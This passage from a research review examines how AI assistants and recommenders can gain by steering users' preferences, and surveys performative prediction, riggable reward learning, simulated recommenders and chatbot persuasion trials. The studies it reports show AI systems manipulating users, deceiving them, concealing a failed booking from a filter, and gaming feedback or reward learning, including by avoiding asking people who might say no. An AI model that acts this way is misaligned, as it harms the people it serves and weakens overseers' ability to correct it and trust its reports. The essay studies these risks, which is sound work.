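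Most people would side with natural Bob, because the AI made him a conspiracy theorist against his wishes. But the same mathematics describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but if the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and wants it to keep nudging her, even when she is tired.

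Many people would be more inclined to side with the later preferences here, though others would call the nudges paternalistic. The states, actions, ratings and transitions are the same in both cases, so under a rule based only on these, the AI must influence both Bob and Diana or neither. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but not Bob must rely on something outside the model.

One objection is that the model is merely incomplete and designers should add whatever distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that this could work in principle but doubt that designers could identify everything relevant and get people to express it as ratings. People may also care how their preferences change, such as whether an AI changed them by argument or by deceit. In a DR-MDP, reward functions rate actions and states of the world, so they can express such concerns only indirectly.

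Designers could also treat θ as part of the state and use a single reward function that depends on it. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with a well-defined best policy. But to write that reward function, they have to decide which rating counts at each step. If they choose the person's current rating, the result is real-time reward again, which gives the AI an incentive to influence Bob.

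Deferring to the person has the same problem. If the AI had to ask Bob before every action, natural Bob would refuse the first conspiracy theory and stay as he was, but only if he understood what it would do to him. Once he had changed, he would approve each further step, and his approval would no longer show that the AI was right to change him. An order to stop is just as ambiguous, because altered Bob would also give one if the AI tried to change him back.

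### What the model takes for granted

The DR-MDP assumes that the person's possible reward functions, and how the AI's actions change them, are known in advance. In practice, designers would have to learn these things from people's behaviour and ratings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that data from enough different people might be enough, provided that people with the same θ have the same reward function and change in the same ways. They argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their case, because the conflict between Bob's two reward functions remains even then.

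The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that influence can be the best policy, but not that it often is. The model describes only one person at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites it as an account of how an AI may manipulate a single user or fail to keep up with her changing preferences, then considers whole populations, where social connections and differences between people also matter.

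The assumption of full knowledge also limits what the model can show about learning. The AI can predict Bob perfectly both before and after it changes him, so it has no reason to make him more predictable. It changes him because he then gives higher ratings. Rob has to work out what Alice wants from noisy evidence, so he might also gain from changing her so that her choices are easier to predict.

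## Making people predictable instead of learning about them

Rob can deal with Alice's changing tastes by learning more about her. He can also steer her towards tastes that change less, which leaves him less to learn. Russell claims that social media algorithms already steer their users in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that in pursuit of clicks the algorithms learn to make people "more predictable in their clicking behaviour", which may be adding to polarisation and extremism. His source is a magazine article that he co-wrote. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) quotes a blunter version from *Human Compatible*, where he says that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences rather than show them what they already like.

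Predictability can help a system that maximises clicks. Suppose a user wants political news on half of her visits and sport on the other half, and the system can't tell which. Whatever it shows her, she clicks half the time. If it could turn her into someone who always wants politics, she would click every time. But someone who never clicks is also perfectly predictable, and she earns the company nothing, so maximising clicks and maximising predictability are different objectives. Most of the mathematics deals with a firm that only wants to predict people accurately, which is a simpler case than Russell's.

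### Two ways to predict accurately

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to an authoritative forecast and so make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). For example, if a forecast of 40% support for a candidate leads to 45%, and a forecast of 60% leads to 55%, some forecast in between will be exactly right. There may be several such forecasts, and a forecaster who cares only about being right has no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

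Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write f for a predictive model and D(f) for the way people behave once a firm is using f. Risk(f, D) is the average error that f makes on people who behave as in D. The firm's error after it starts using f is then Risk(f, D(f)), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. If the firm is currently using another model, g, the performative risk of f splits into two terms:

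Risk(f, D(f)) = Risk(f, D(g)) + [Risk(f, D(f)) − Risk(f, D(g))]

The first term is the error f would make on people as they behave now, and a firm reduces it by learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by people responding to f. A firm reduces this term by steering, or moving people towards behaviour that f predicts better.

Suppose Alice clicks on a hotel advertisement half the time, and nothing the system can observe helps predict when. The best prediction is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 whether she clicks or not, and more data would not reduce it. If the system steers her into clicking 90% of the time and predicts 90%, the average squared error falls to 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The error would also be 0.09 if the system put her off hotels so that she clicked 10% of the time, and it predicted 10%.

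If a firm takes steering into account and finds the best model, its error after deployment will never be higher than that of a firm that only learns. It can still choose the model that learning alone would produce, so it will choose a different one only if that lowers the error. Finding the best model is hard, because data about how people behave under one model generally don't show how they would behave under another.

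Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the prediction shifts the outcome. To illustrate, suppose a user clicks on a video 70% of the time if the platform predicts 50%. Each extra percentage point in the prediction raises her click rate by 0.2 points, because the platform displays the video more prominently.

| How the platform chooses its prediction | Prediction | Click rate that results | Squared error |
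|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the data from when it predicted 50% | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrains until the prediction stops changing | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimises the error after deployment | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The lowest error comes from a prediction that is more than six points too high. The exaggeration adds a small error, but it also pushes the user closer to always clicking, which reduces the error by more.

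Ordinary retraining also moves her part of the way. A platform that keeps fitting its model to the latest data will predict 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and settle at 75%, even though nobody there has tried to steer anyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data match the model perfectly and nothing the platform observes suggests that another model could do better.

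### Making a prediction come true

Statisticians divide prediction error into three parts. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data because the model has the wrong form, variance is the error from having too little data, and noise is the part of the outcome that the model's inputs can't predict. Better models and more data reduce bias and variance. Shmueli and Tafti point out that a platform able to change behaviour can also reduce error by pushing people towards what it has already predicted.

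They illustrate this with an invented ride-sharing company that wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurer. When the insurer asks for a demonstration, the company predicts how much each driver in a sample will use its app while driving a week later. During that week, a reinforcement-learning system varies the notifications each driver receives, and it gets more reward the closer the driver's behaviour comes to the prediction. If the company has predicted heavy use for someone who would otherwise have used the app very little, the system sends more notifications. This makes the scores look accurate, but it also makes some drivers more dangerous.

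This method can make a prediction come true that would otherwise have been wrong, so accurate predictions don't show that the company understood the drivers. The scores may also stop being accurate when the insurer uses them for other drivers, whom nobody is pushing. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. Their scenario also requires someone to make minimising prediction error the system's objective, by design or by mistake, whereas Russell claims that maximising clicks has the same result.

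### How much a firm can gain by steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, put a limit on the gain. They define a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by any action open to it:

P = max over actions f of the average over people of distance(their data now, their data if the firm does f)

Let L be the most that the error can change when the data change by one unit. Proposition 1 of the paper states that

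error after deployment with learning alone ≤ lowest possible error after deployment + 4LP

The factor of 4 comes from doubling twice. Any action moves people's data by at most P on average from where it is now, so the data produced by two different models are at most 2P apart. Moving from the old data to the new can therefore change a model's error by at most 2LP. This change is counted twice, once for the model the firm learned and once for the best possible model, for a total of at most 4LP.

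In the hotel advertisement example, changing one click to a non-click changes the squared error by at most 1, so L = 1. If the most the system can do is move Alice's click rate by 40 percentage points, P is 0.4 and the limit on the gain is 1.6. The actual gain was 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The limit isn't useful here because a squared error can't exceed 1 anyway. It is more informative when power is small. If the system could move her click rate by only one point, the limit would be 0.04 and the actual gain 0.0001. Proposition 1 therefore guarantees that a firm with little power gains little by steering, but it doesn't show that a powerful firm gains much.

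Hardt and colleagues also examine what gives a firm this power, using a model in which people adapt themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm, much as video makers adjust their videos to rank higher. People in the model will not put more effort into adapting than they gain from using the service instead of the best alternative, so good alternatives limit the firm's power. With two firms offering interchangeable services, the power of each can fall to zero. Personalisation increases a firm's power, because a firm that can treat every user differently can get each of them to adapt as much as that user is willing to.

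In another version, many firms share the same users, and each user picks a firm at random. When one of 100 firms changes its model, it reaches only 1% of the users, so it does about as well by learning as it could by steering. If the firms collude, they have the power of a monopoly. By these standards, a personal assistant like Rob would have a good deal of power over Alice, because he deals with her individually and no rival has ten years of her records.

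Performative power measures changes in people's data, which can happen without any change in what they want. Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating it from studies of display position, since swapping the first and second items on a page changes what people click. Someone who clicks on a hotel because it is at the top of the list may have the same taste in hotels as before. The results on learning and steering therefore prove that a firm can gain by changing behaviour, whereas Russell claims that systems change preferences. Changing preferences is one way to change behaviour, but it may be slower and harder than rearranging a page.

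### Steering by an AI that serves current preferences

A firm that sells predictions has an interest in accuracy. An AI whose only goal is to give a person what she currently prefers can have the same interest, because it has to estimate her preferences. The calculation below uses the drift model to quantify this interest. It is an illustration, not a published theorem.

Rob's loss on each trip is the squared error of his estimate. With drift of q = 1 and noise of r = 4, the squared error after each observation settles at 1.56. Suppose he can make her tastes steadier, perhaps by showing her the same few hotels every time and never mentioning the others. If this cuts q to 0.1, his squared error falls to 0.58.

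To get the same result by learning, he would have to cut the noise in his observations from 4 to about 0.93. Averaging independent answers divides the noise by the number of answers, so he would need between four and five answers on every trip instead of one.

| What Rob does | Squared error before observing | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Gets one answer per trip | 2.56 | 1.56 |
| Gets four answers per trip | 1.62 | 0.62 |
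| Gets five answers per trip | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| Gets one answer per trip and cuts the drift by 90% | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Steering is worth up to 0.98 per trip to Rob, so he gains by it if he loses less than that by steering, and less than he would lose by asking the extra questions. He will probably lose less by steering if Alice dislikes interruptions and doesn't notice which hotels he leaves out.

The difference is larger when Rob has to decide in advance. However many questions he asks today, his error about the next trip can't fall below q, which is 1 unless he steers. Steering lowers it to 0.68. For a trip ten steps after his last observation, even perfect observation would leave an error of 10, while steering with ordinary observation leaves 1.58. An AI that makes long-term plans for someone therefore has more reason to steady that person's preferences than one that handles each request as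 it comes.

Alice doesn't become easier to please in this example. She may not like the hotels more or rate them higher than before, so this incentive is separate from the one that led the AI to change Bob. Rob serves her current preferences faithfully throughout, but keeping her tastes steady is still a form of influence, and his loss function doesn't account for it.

Steering also removes much of Rob's reason to defer. For a hotel that he expects to be worth 10 points, asking Alice before an observation gains him 2.6 points when her tastes drift freely, but less than 0.5 once he has cut the drift by 90%. After an observation, the gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.3. An AI that can influence drift has a reason to reduce it, so drift may not be a lasting source of uncertainty and deference.

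### Simulated agents that stabilise their partners

*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to study a very similar situation, in which an agent learns about a changing partner and can also influence the changes. The partner's strategy changes, rather than its preferences. In the paper's example, a beach volleyball player has a teammate who wavers between going for the ball and staying back. The player could try to model completely when the teammate does which, or she could always step back herself, so that the teammate settles into always going for the ball.

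In their method, the agent never sees its partner's strategy directly. It learns to predict the next strategy from the previous round of play, and its reward is a weighted average of success at the task and stability:

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward − β × distance between the last two predicted strategies

The weight β is between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on keeping the partner the same. In one task, the agent tries to get close to a partner hidden on a circle. The partner moves to the next hiding place if the agent finishes a round inside the circle, and stays where it is if the agent finishes outside. The agent learned to finish outside every time, so it had only one hiding place to find.

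Across seven simulated tasks, the agent with the stability reward did about as well as, or better than, a comparison agent that could see the partner's strategy. In two of the tasks, the comparison agent earned the same reward without stabilising its partner. That fits the calculation for Rob, since an agent that gets the information without having to influence its partner has less need to steer. However, in a version of the circle task with infinitely many hiding places, the comparison agent also learned to stabilise its partner.

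Another comparison agent modelled how its partner responded to it but had no stability reward. In a communication task, it found after about 1,250 rounds that it could stabilise its partner by taking a detour. The detour reduced its task reward at first, so it stopped before reaching the long-term benefit. The agent with the stability reward had learned to stabilise its partner by about round 250 and then did well at the task. An AI may therefore fail to learn to make people predictable even when doing so would increase its reward in the long run.

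The partners were simple programs that the researchers wrote to be stabilisable. Wang and colleagues note that stabilising isn't always possible. They leave work with people for the future, but expect that stabilising a person's strategy could help a robot learn much faster. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of research on agents that never stop learning, considers settings where change comes partly from the agent and partly from causes outside its control. It calls these settings "less common in the literature to date", although they seem closest to many real applications.

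### What steering does to the evidence

Steering people can also make it harder to learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn about a population from a sample of people who have reacted to its predictions. The researchers prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do on new people than on its own data. These limits rise with the share of the sample that has reacted, so they describe a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

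One illustration of the trade-off uses German employment records. A job centre might use a model to predict who will be unemployed for a long time, and give training to the people at highest risk. If the training works, the records will show people with high predicted risk finding jobs, and a model fitted to these records may misjudge similar people elsewhere who have had no training.

In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816 (3%) had changed two weeks later. Rodemann and colleagues treat these changes as responses to predictions. They calculate that, with 95% probability, the retrained model's error on new people exceeds its error on its training data by at most 0.3. Error here is the standard measure for predicted probabilities, on which a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3, and the changed records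 account for the other 0.29.

For a second group of 41,585 people, the researchers simulated policies that trained between 1% and 50% of the group, assuming the training always worked. The guarantee weakened as more people received training. They advise relying on the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react.

These are limits on the worst case, so the actual errors could be much smaller. The German figures are meant as an illustration, since a real application would need records of past predictions, which are seldom available. The theory also assumes that the learner does not know how people will react, but Rob might know how Alice will. He also only needs to predict Alice as she is after he has changed her, so he doesn't have to generalise from her to anyone else.

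Even so, the trade-off matters to anyone who wants to know what Alice would have wanted without Rob. Each time Rob steadies her tastes, he gets better at predicting her but loses evidence about how her tastes would have developed without him. An AI whose objective depended on what she would have wanted without its influence would have a reason not to steer her. Rob's objective depends on what she wants now, so losing that evidence doesn't make it harder for him to achieve.

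### Choosing the evidence

An AI can also control what it learns without changing anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The parents' opinions are fixed, but the child chooses whether to ask the mother or the father, and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker will earn a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, while becoming a doctor will earn only 1 under the doctor's.

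Armstrong and colleagues distinguish learning processes by how far the learner's actions can affect the result. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not alter. It is unriggable if no policy can shift the average of the reward functions that the learner expects to end up with. Formally, if h stands for a complete history of actions and observations and e(h) for the average reward function learned from that history, then

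Σ P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

where the sum is over all histories. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced. The child's situation can be of any of these kinds, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
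|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each career equally likely, independently for each parent | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents are independent, the child can't expect to do better by asking one than the other. But if they happen to disagree, the child's career still depends on which parent the child asked. When the child knows both answers in advance, asking is only a way of choosing the more rewarding career.

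An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding which side it plays. Normally it gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can change this so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Whether or not it makes the change, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

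A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Choice | Value by the banker's reward function | Value by the doctor's reward function | Reward function learned | Reward the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
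| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 higher under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because it compares 9 on the banker's scale with 1 on the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to lose reward in this way. Not every riggable process causes such a loss, but any of them can be made to by relabelling the reward functions in some way.

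They then trained agents on a small grid with the money on one side, a stethoscope on the other, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. They also trained comparison agents that counted the mother's answer as correct whatever route they took. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the comparison agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The riggable agent went to ask the mother first and earned 9.5.

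When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent asked neither. Without asking, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued going for the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1, while the comparison agent scored 0.9. This matters for deference because if Rob suspects that Alice will say no, and his objective changes only when she says it, he does better by not asking. Good's theorem doesn't apply to him, because asking would change his utilities as well as his information.

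In the original assistance game, learning is uninfluenceable because θ is set at random at the start and Rob can only find out what it is. This also holds if θ changes over time for reasons unrelated to him. The process becomes riggable if his objective is whatever Alice says last, or whatever she comes to want, and he can influence what she says or wants. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct an AI's objective during operation.

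### When the incentive disappears

An AI has no incentive to steer people if it has no power over them. The steering term is zero in that case, because people behave the same way whichever model the AI uses. If the AI has a little power, Proposition 1 limits how much it can gain by steering.

The incentive also disappears if the objective doesn't reward the effects of steering, as when a firm fits its model to old data and never checks how well the model does afterwards. In practice, firms often choose between models by trying them on live users and keeping the one that performs best. Hardt and colleagues count such tests as a way of optimising the error after deployment, so a firm can end up selecting the model that steers best even if it trained every candidate only to fit old data. A model can also influence people without any incentive to do so, as in the example of the platform that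 went from 70% to 75% by retraining.

Finally, steering isn't worthwhile if the effort outweighs the reduction in error. Suppose steadying Alice's tastes takes a one-time effort equivalent to 50 units of squared error. Steering reduces Rob's squared error by 0.98 per trip, so he needs about 50 trips to make up for the effort. He has no reason to make it for someone who will travel with him only 20 times. Better observation can also make steering unnecessary for decisions that Rob makes on the spot. If he observes Alice very precisely, with r = 0.04, cutting q from 1 to 0.1 lowers his error after an observation only from 0.039 to 0.031, which is hardly worth any effort. But his error about a trip ten steps ahead still falls from about 10 to about 1, so most of the incentive to steer remains for long-term plans.

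## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

Russell's claim that algorithms change people to make them easier to predict raises three questions. Do recommender systems and chatbots change what people want? Does their training reward them for doing so? And do people become more predictable as a result? The answers can differ. For example, a year of Rob's suggestions might give Alice a taste for guesthouses even if his training didn't reward him for changing her preferences and her bookings became no easier to predict.

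Most research on the second question used simulated users and was done before 2025. Since then, randomised trials have tested whether chatbots change people's attitudes and choices, which bears on the first question. The third question has the least evidence.

### Simulated users who respond to what they see

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell simulated users whose preferences change with the content they see. They represented each preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are opposite.

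At every step, the recommender shows a mix of content and the user picks one item. The probability that she picks item x is proportional to

(share of x in the mix) × exp(β × engagement from x)

When β is zero, she picks at random from the mix. As β rises, she more consistently picks what she likes. She expects future content to resemble what is common now, so she then tends to adopt a preference that such content would satisfy.

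The users started with preferences around 130 degrees. The researchers gave β two peaks, with a value of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees, so a user near 270 degrees was both more predictable and more engaged. Under a recommender that showed random content, most users drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement drove users to the 270-degree peak and concentrated them there. A myopic recommender, which maximised engagement only at the current step, did the same to a lesser extent.

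In this simulation, training rewarded influence, and users became more predictable. But the researchers had designed the simulated users so that both effects were possible. They say that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. The experiment shows that a recommender trained only on engagement can find predictable preferences and lead people to them if people have such preferences, but it can't show that real people have them.

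Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reach a starker result on the second question with a simpler rule. Alice's preference p and a hotel's features q are both vectors of length 1, and her rating of the hotel is their product p·q, which lies between −1 and 1. After a stay, her preference becomes

p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η is how strongly a stay affects her. She moves towards hotels she likes and away from hotels she dislikes. If Rob books the same hotel every time, her rating r after t stays follows

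1/rₜ² − 1 = (1/r₀² − 1) / (1 + η)^(2t)

With η = 0.1 and a first rating of 0.5, her rating rises to 0.83 after ten stays and 0.995 after thirty. Rob only needs to know that she likes the hotel a little. His total shortfall from perfect ratings then stays below a fixed limit, however long he continues. Maximising ratings therefore rewards him for steering Alice and gives him almost no reason to learn about her.

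In Dean and Morgenstern's model, recommending each user the item nearest to her taste makes the preferences of all users near an item converge on it, a loss of variety they call mode collapse. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) likewise finds, in another model, that aggressively recommending certain items narrows what users prefer. It also points out that recommendations can become biased even when preferences stay fixed, because the algorithm collects the most data on whatever it already recommends. Narrowing recommendations are therefore weak evidence that users' preferences have changed.

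Both models assume that recommendations affect preferences. Dean and Morgenstern also mention evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, which would push their preferences the other way.

### Incentives that training uncovers

An objective can reward influence without the system learning to exploit that incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such an incentive hidden and test what leads a system to act on it. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by one half and raises its next reward by 1. They trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect, and with the simplest training method it nearly always did.

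They then added a second layer of training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. A likely reason is that agents that had cooperated one step earlier were scoring well when the lowest scorers were replaced. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method with no second layer, also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that repeats its choices usually cooperates right after cooperating, so Q-learning partly credited the new choice with the benefit of the previous one.

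Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news recommender to predict clicks. Showing a reader an article always increased her interest in its topic, and readers with little interest in the top article came back less often. Over 20 trials, the second layer of training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also moved readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. A single type is easy to predict, but this happened partly because the recommender lost the other readers, which can occur without any individual becoming more predictable.

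Here too, the designers built the shift into the environment. They tested whether a change in the training method would increase it, so the study addresses the second question. The second layer increased the shift only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate recommenders trained with it shifted readers less than ordinarily trained ones did, which suggests that the incentive matters more as systems improve. The researchers also tried moving each agent between copies of its environment, so that another agent would get the benefit of its influence. This largely worked in the cooperation test but failed in the news recommender.

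These results weaken the objection that deployed systems optimise over too short a period to benefit from influencing users. The training process as a whole can reward influence even if each recommendation maximises only the next click. The live tests that firms use to choose between models can reward it in the same way. Carroll and colleagues also describe a growing trend, led by YouTube and Meta among others, of optimising for long-term engagement. Neither point shows that a deployed recommender has learned a strategy of influencing users.

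A designer could also deliberately reward a system for influencing its users. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with incentives to shift users' political beliefs. The thesis describes this as a possible future use and does not claim that anyone is doing it now.

### Holding preferences steady

To avoid shifting its users' preferences, a platform would first have to predict the shifts without observing the preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network estimated a user's next preference from what the user had seen and chosen so far. The researchers assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, so they could train the network by comparing the choices its estimates implied with the choices the simulated users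 made.

The network forecast the effect of a new recommender by simulating the user. At each step, the recommender showed a mix of content, the network predicted the user's choice, and both were added to the history for the next step. The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how preferences change. However, its training histories came from recommenders that chose much of their content at random. A platform that never randomized its recommendations would have less to learn from.

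The researchers then chose a range of changes they would accept, called a trust region, and added a penalty for moving users outside it. They scored each item a user chose by three equally weighted measures: her actual preference at the time, her initial preference, and the preference she would have had with a random recommender, which stands in for the inaction policy. The totals below come from training on the simulated users themselves.

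| What the recommender maximised | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at the current step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender eventually showed content that had no value under its users' original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, to less than the myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that depends on engagement may disagree.

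A real platform would have to train its recommender on the network's simulation of its users instead. When the researchers did this, the penalty lowered engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. The network also overestimated the sum of the unpenalised recommender's three scores, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender well ahead, so its forecasts could be used to tell which of two recommenders was safer, but not to reliably estimate how much harm either would do.

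Dean and Morgenstern take a more direct approach and reward the recommender for keeping a user's preference close to where it began. Always recommending the item nearest to her taste doesn't work, because she moves towards it and stays there. They instead pick among several items at random, with probabilities that make their pulls on her taste cancel out. Suppose two hotels lie 30 degrees to either side of Alice's taste and Rob books them equally often. If she leans towards one of them, the next bookings tend to bring her back. If the hotels were 60 degrees to either side, any small lean would grow with each stay, so Rob needs a varied enough choice of hotels.

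The guarantee also requires that each stay affects Alice less than the one before, since otherwise she never settles. Rob must also know her original taste. Dean and Morgenstern show when her ratings contain enough information to recover it, but leave noisy ratings to later work. In the example, stability lowers Alice's ratings somewhat, because she rates each of the two hotels 0.87 indefinitely, while her rating of a single hotel would climb towards 1.

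The designer here keeps Alice's preferences stable to protect her from manipulation, whereas Rob in the previous section did so because it made her easier to predict. This works in Dean and Morgenstern's model because only recommendations change preferences there, so keeping Alice's preferences stable leaves them as they would have been otherwise. If her preferences also change on their own, a recommender rewarded for stability would have to work against those changes, which is itself a form of influence. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

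### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the second question in language models. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more of what users rated highly and less of what they rated badly. Other language models played the users. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations in four settings.

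| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user's pleasure after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
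| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and at first showed almost no harmful behaviour, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in the Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. Users in the therapy setting already had the harmful wish, so the chatbot gained by learning their preferences rather than changing them. The advice setting comes closer to influence because its users were undecided,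 but Williams and colleagues describe that setup as unrealistic.

The attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, often showed no change after training. With only 2% of users vulnerable, the scores didn't differ from the original model's.

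Most of these conversations lasted one or two turns, so a chatbot doesn't need a long horizon to exploit its users' ratings. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, and they attribute this to unstable training. The experiments therefore don't show whether a chatbot would learn to influence users in ways that raise its ratings only after many steps.

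The study's obvious weakness is that none of its ratings came from real people. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give such ratings. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead their human evaluators.

### Trials with real people

In a randomised trial, the control group shows how much people would have changed anyway, so researchers can measure influence without assuming it in advance. Trials from 2025 and 2026 measure chatbots' influence this way, and some included a later follow-up with participants.

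In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In three of its studies, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, usually about ten months after the conversation. In a fourth study, of 2,888 people, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more real money for charity than professional canvassers did. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking with an AI makes people more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

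| Trial | What the researchers measured again | Time since the conversation | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | All of it |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | A new donation decision | About 4.5 months | None that the researchers could detect |
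| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Attitudes | 5–10 months | 14% |

The two attitude results suggest that most of the effect fades while a small part lasts. If 40% of the effect survived each month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far less than 14%. The comparison is rough, because the trials used different conversations and participants. Human persuaders' effects on attitudes were no longer detectable at the later follow-up.

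The theorem on horizons assumes a permanent change, so it doesn't cover fading effects like these. But an AI could repeat the conversation, and a personal assistant would have many opportunities to do so.

These trials show that a chatbot can influence people when it tries to. They don't address the second question, because the researchers told the chatbots to persuade people rather than testing whether ordinary training would reward it. They also provide only limited evidence on the first question, because persuading someone on one issue may not change what they ultimately want. Someone who comes to support a tax after hearing that it would pay for hospitals may value hospitals as much as before. Under the DR-MDP, her new belief would count as a change in θ, but most people would say that she had learned something or been misled. Intellectual humility, which showed a moderate effect of 0.41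 standard deviations across 400 participants, is closer to a lasting trait, but it isn't a preference either.

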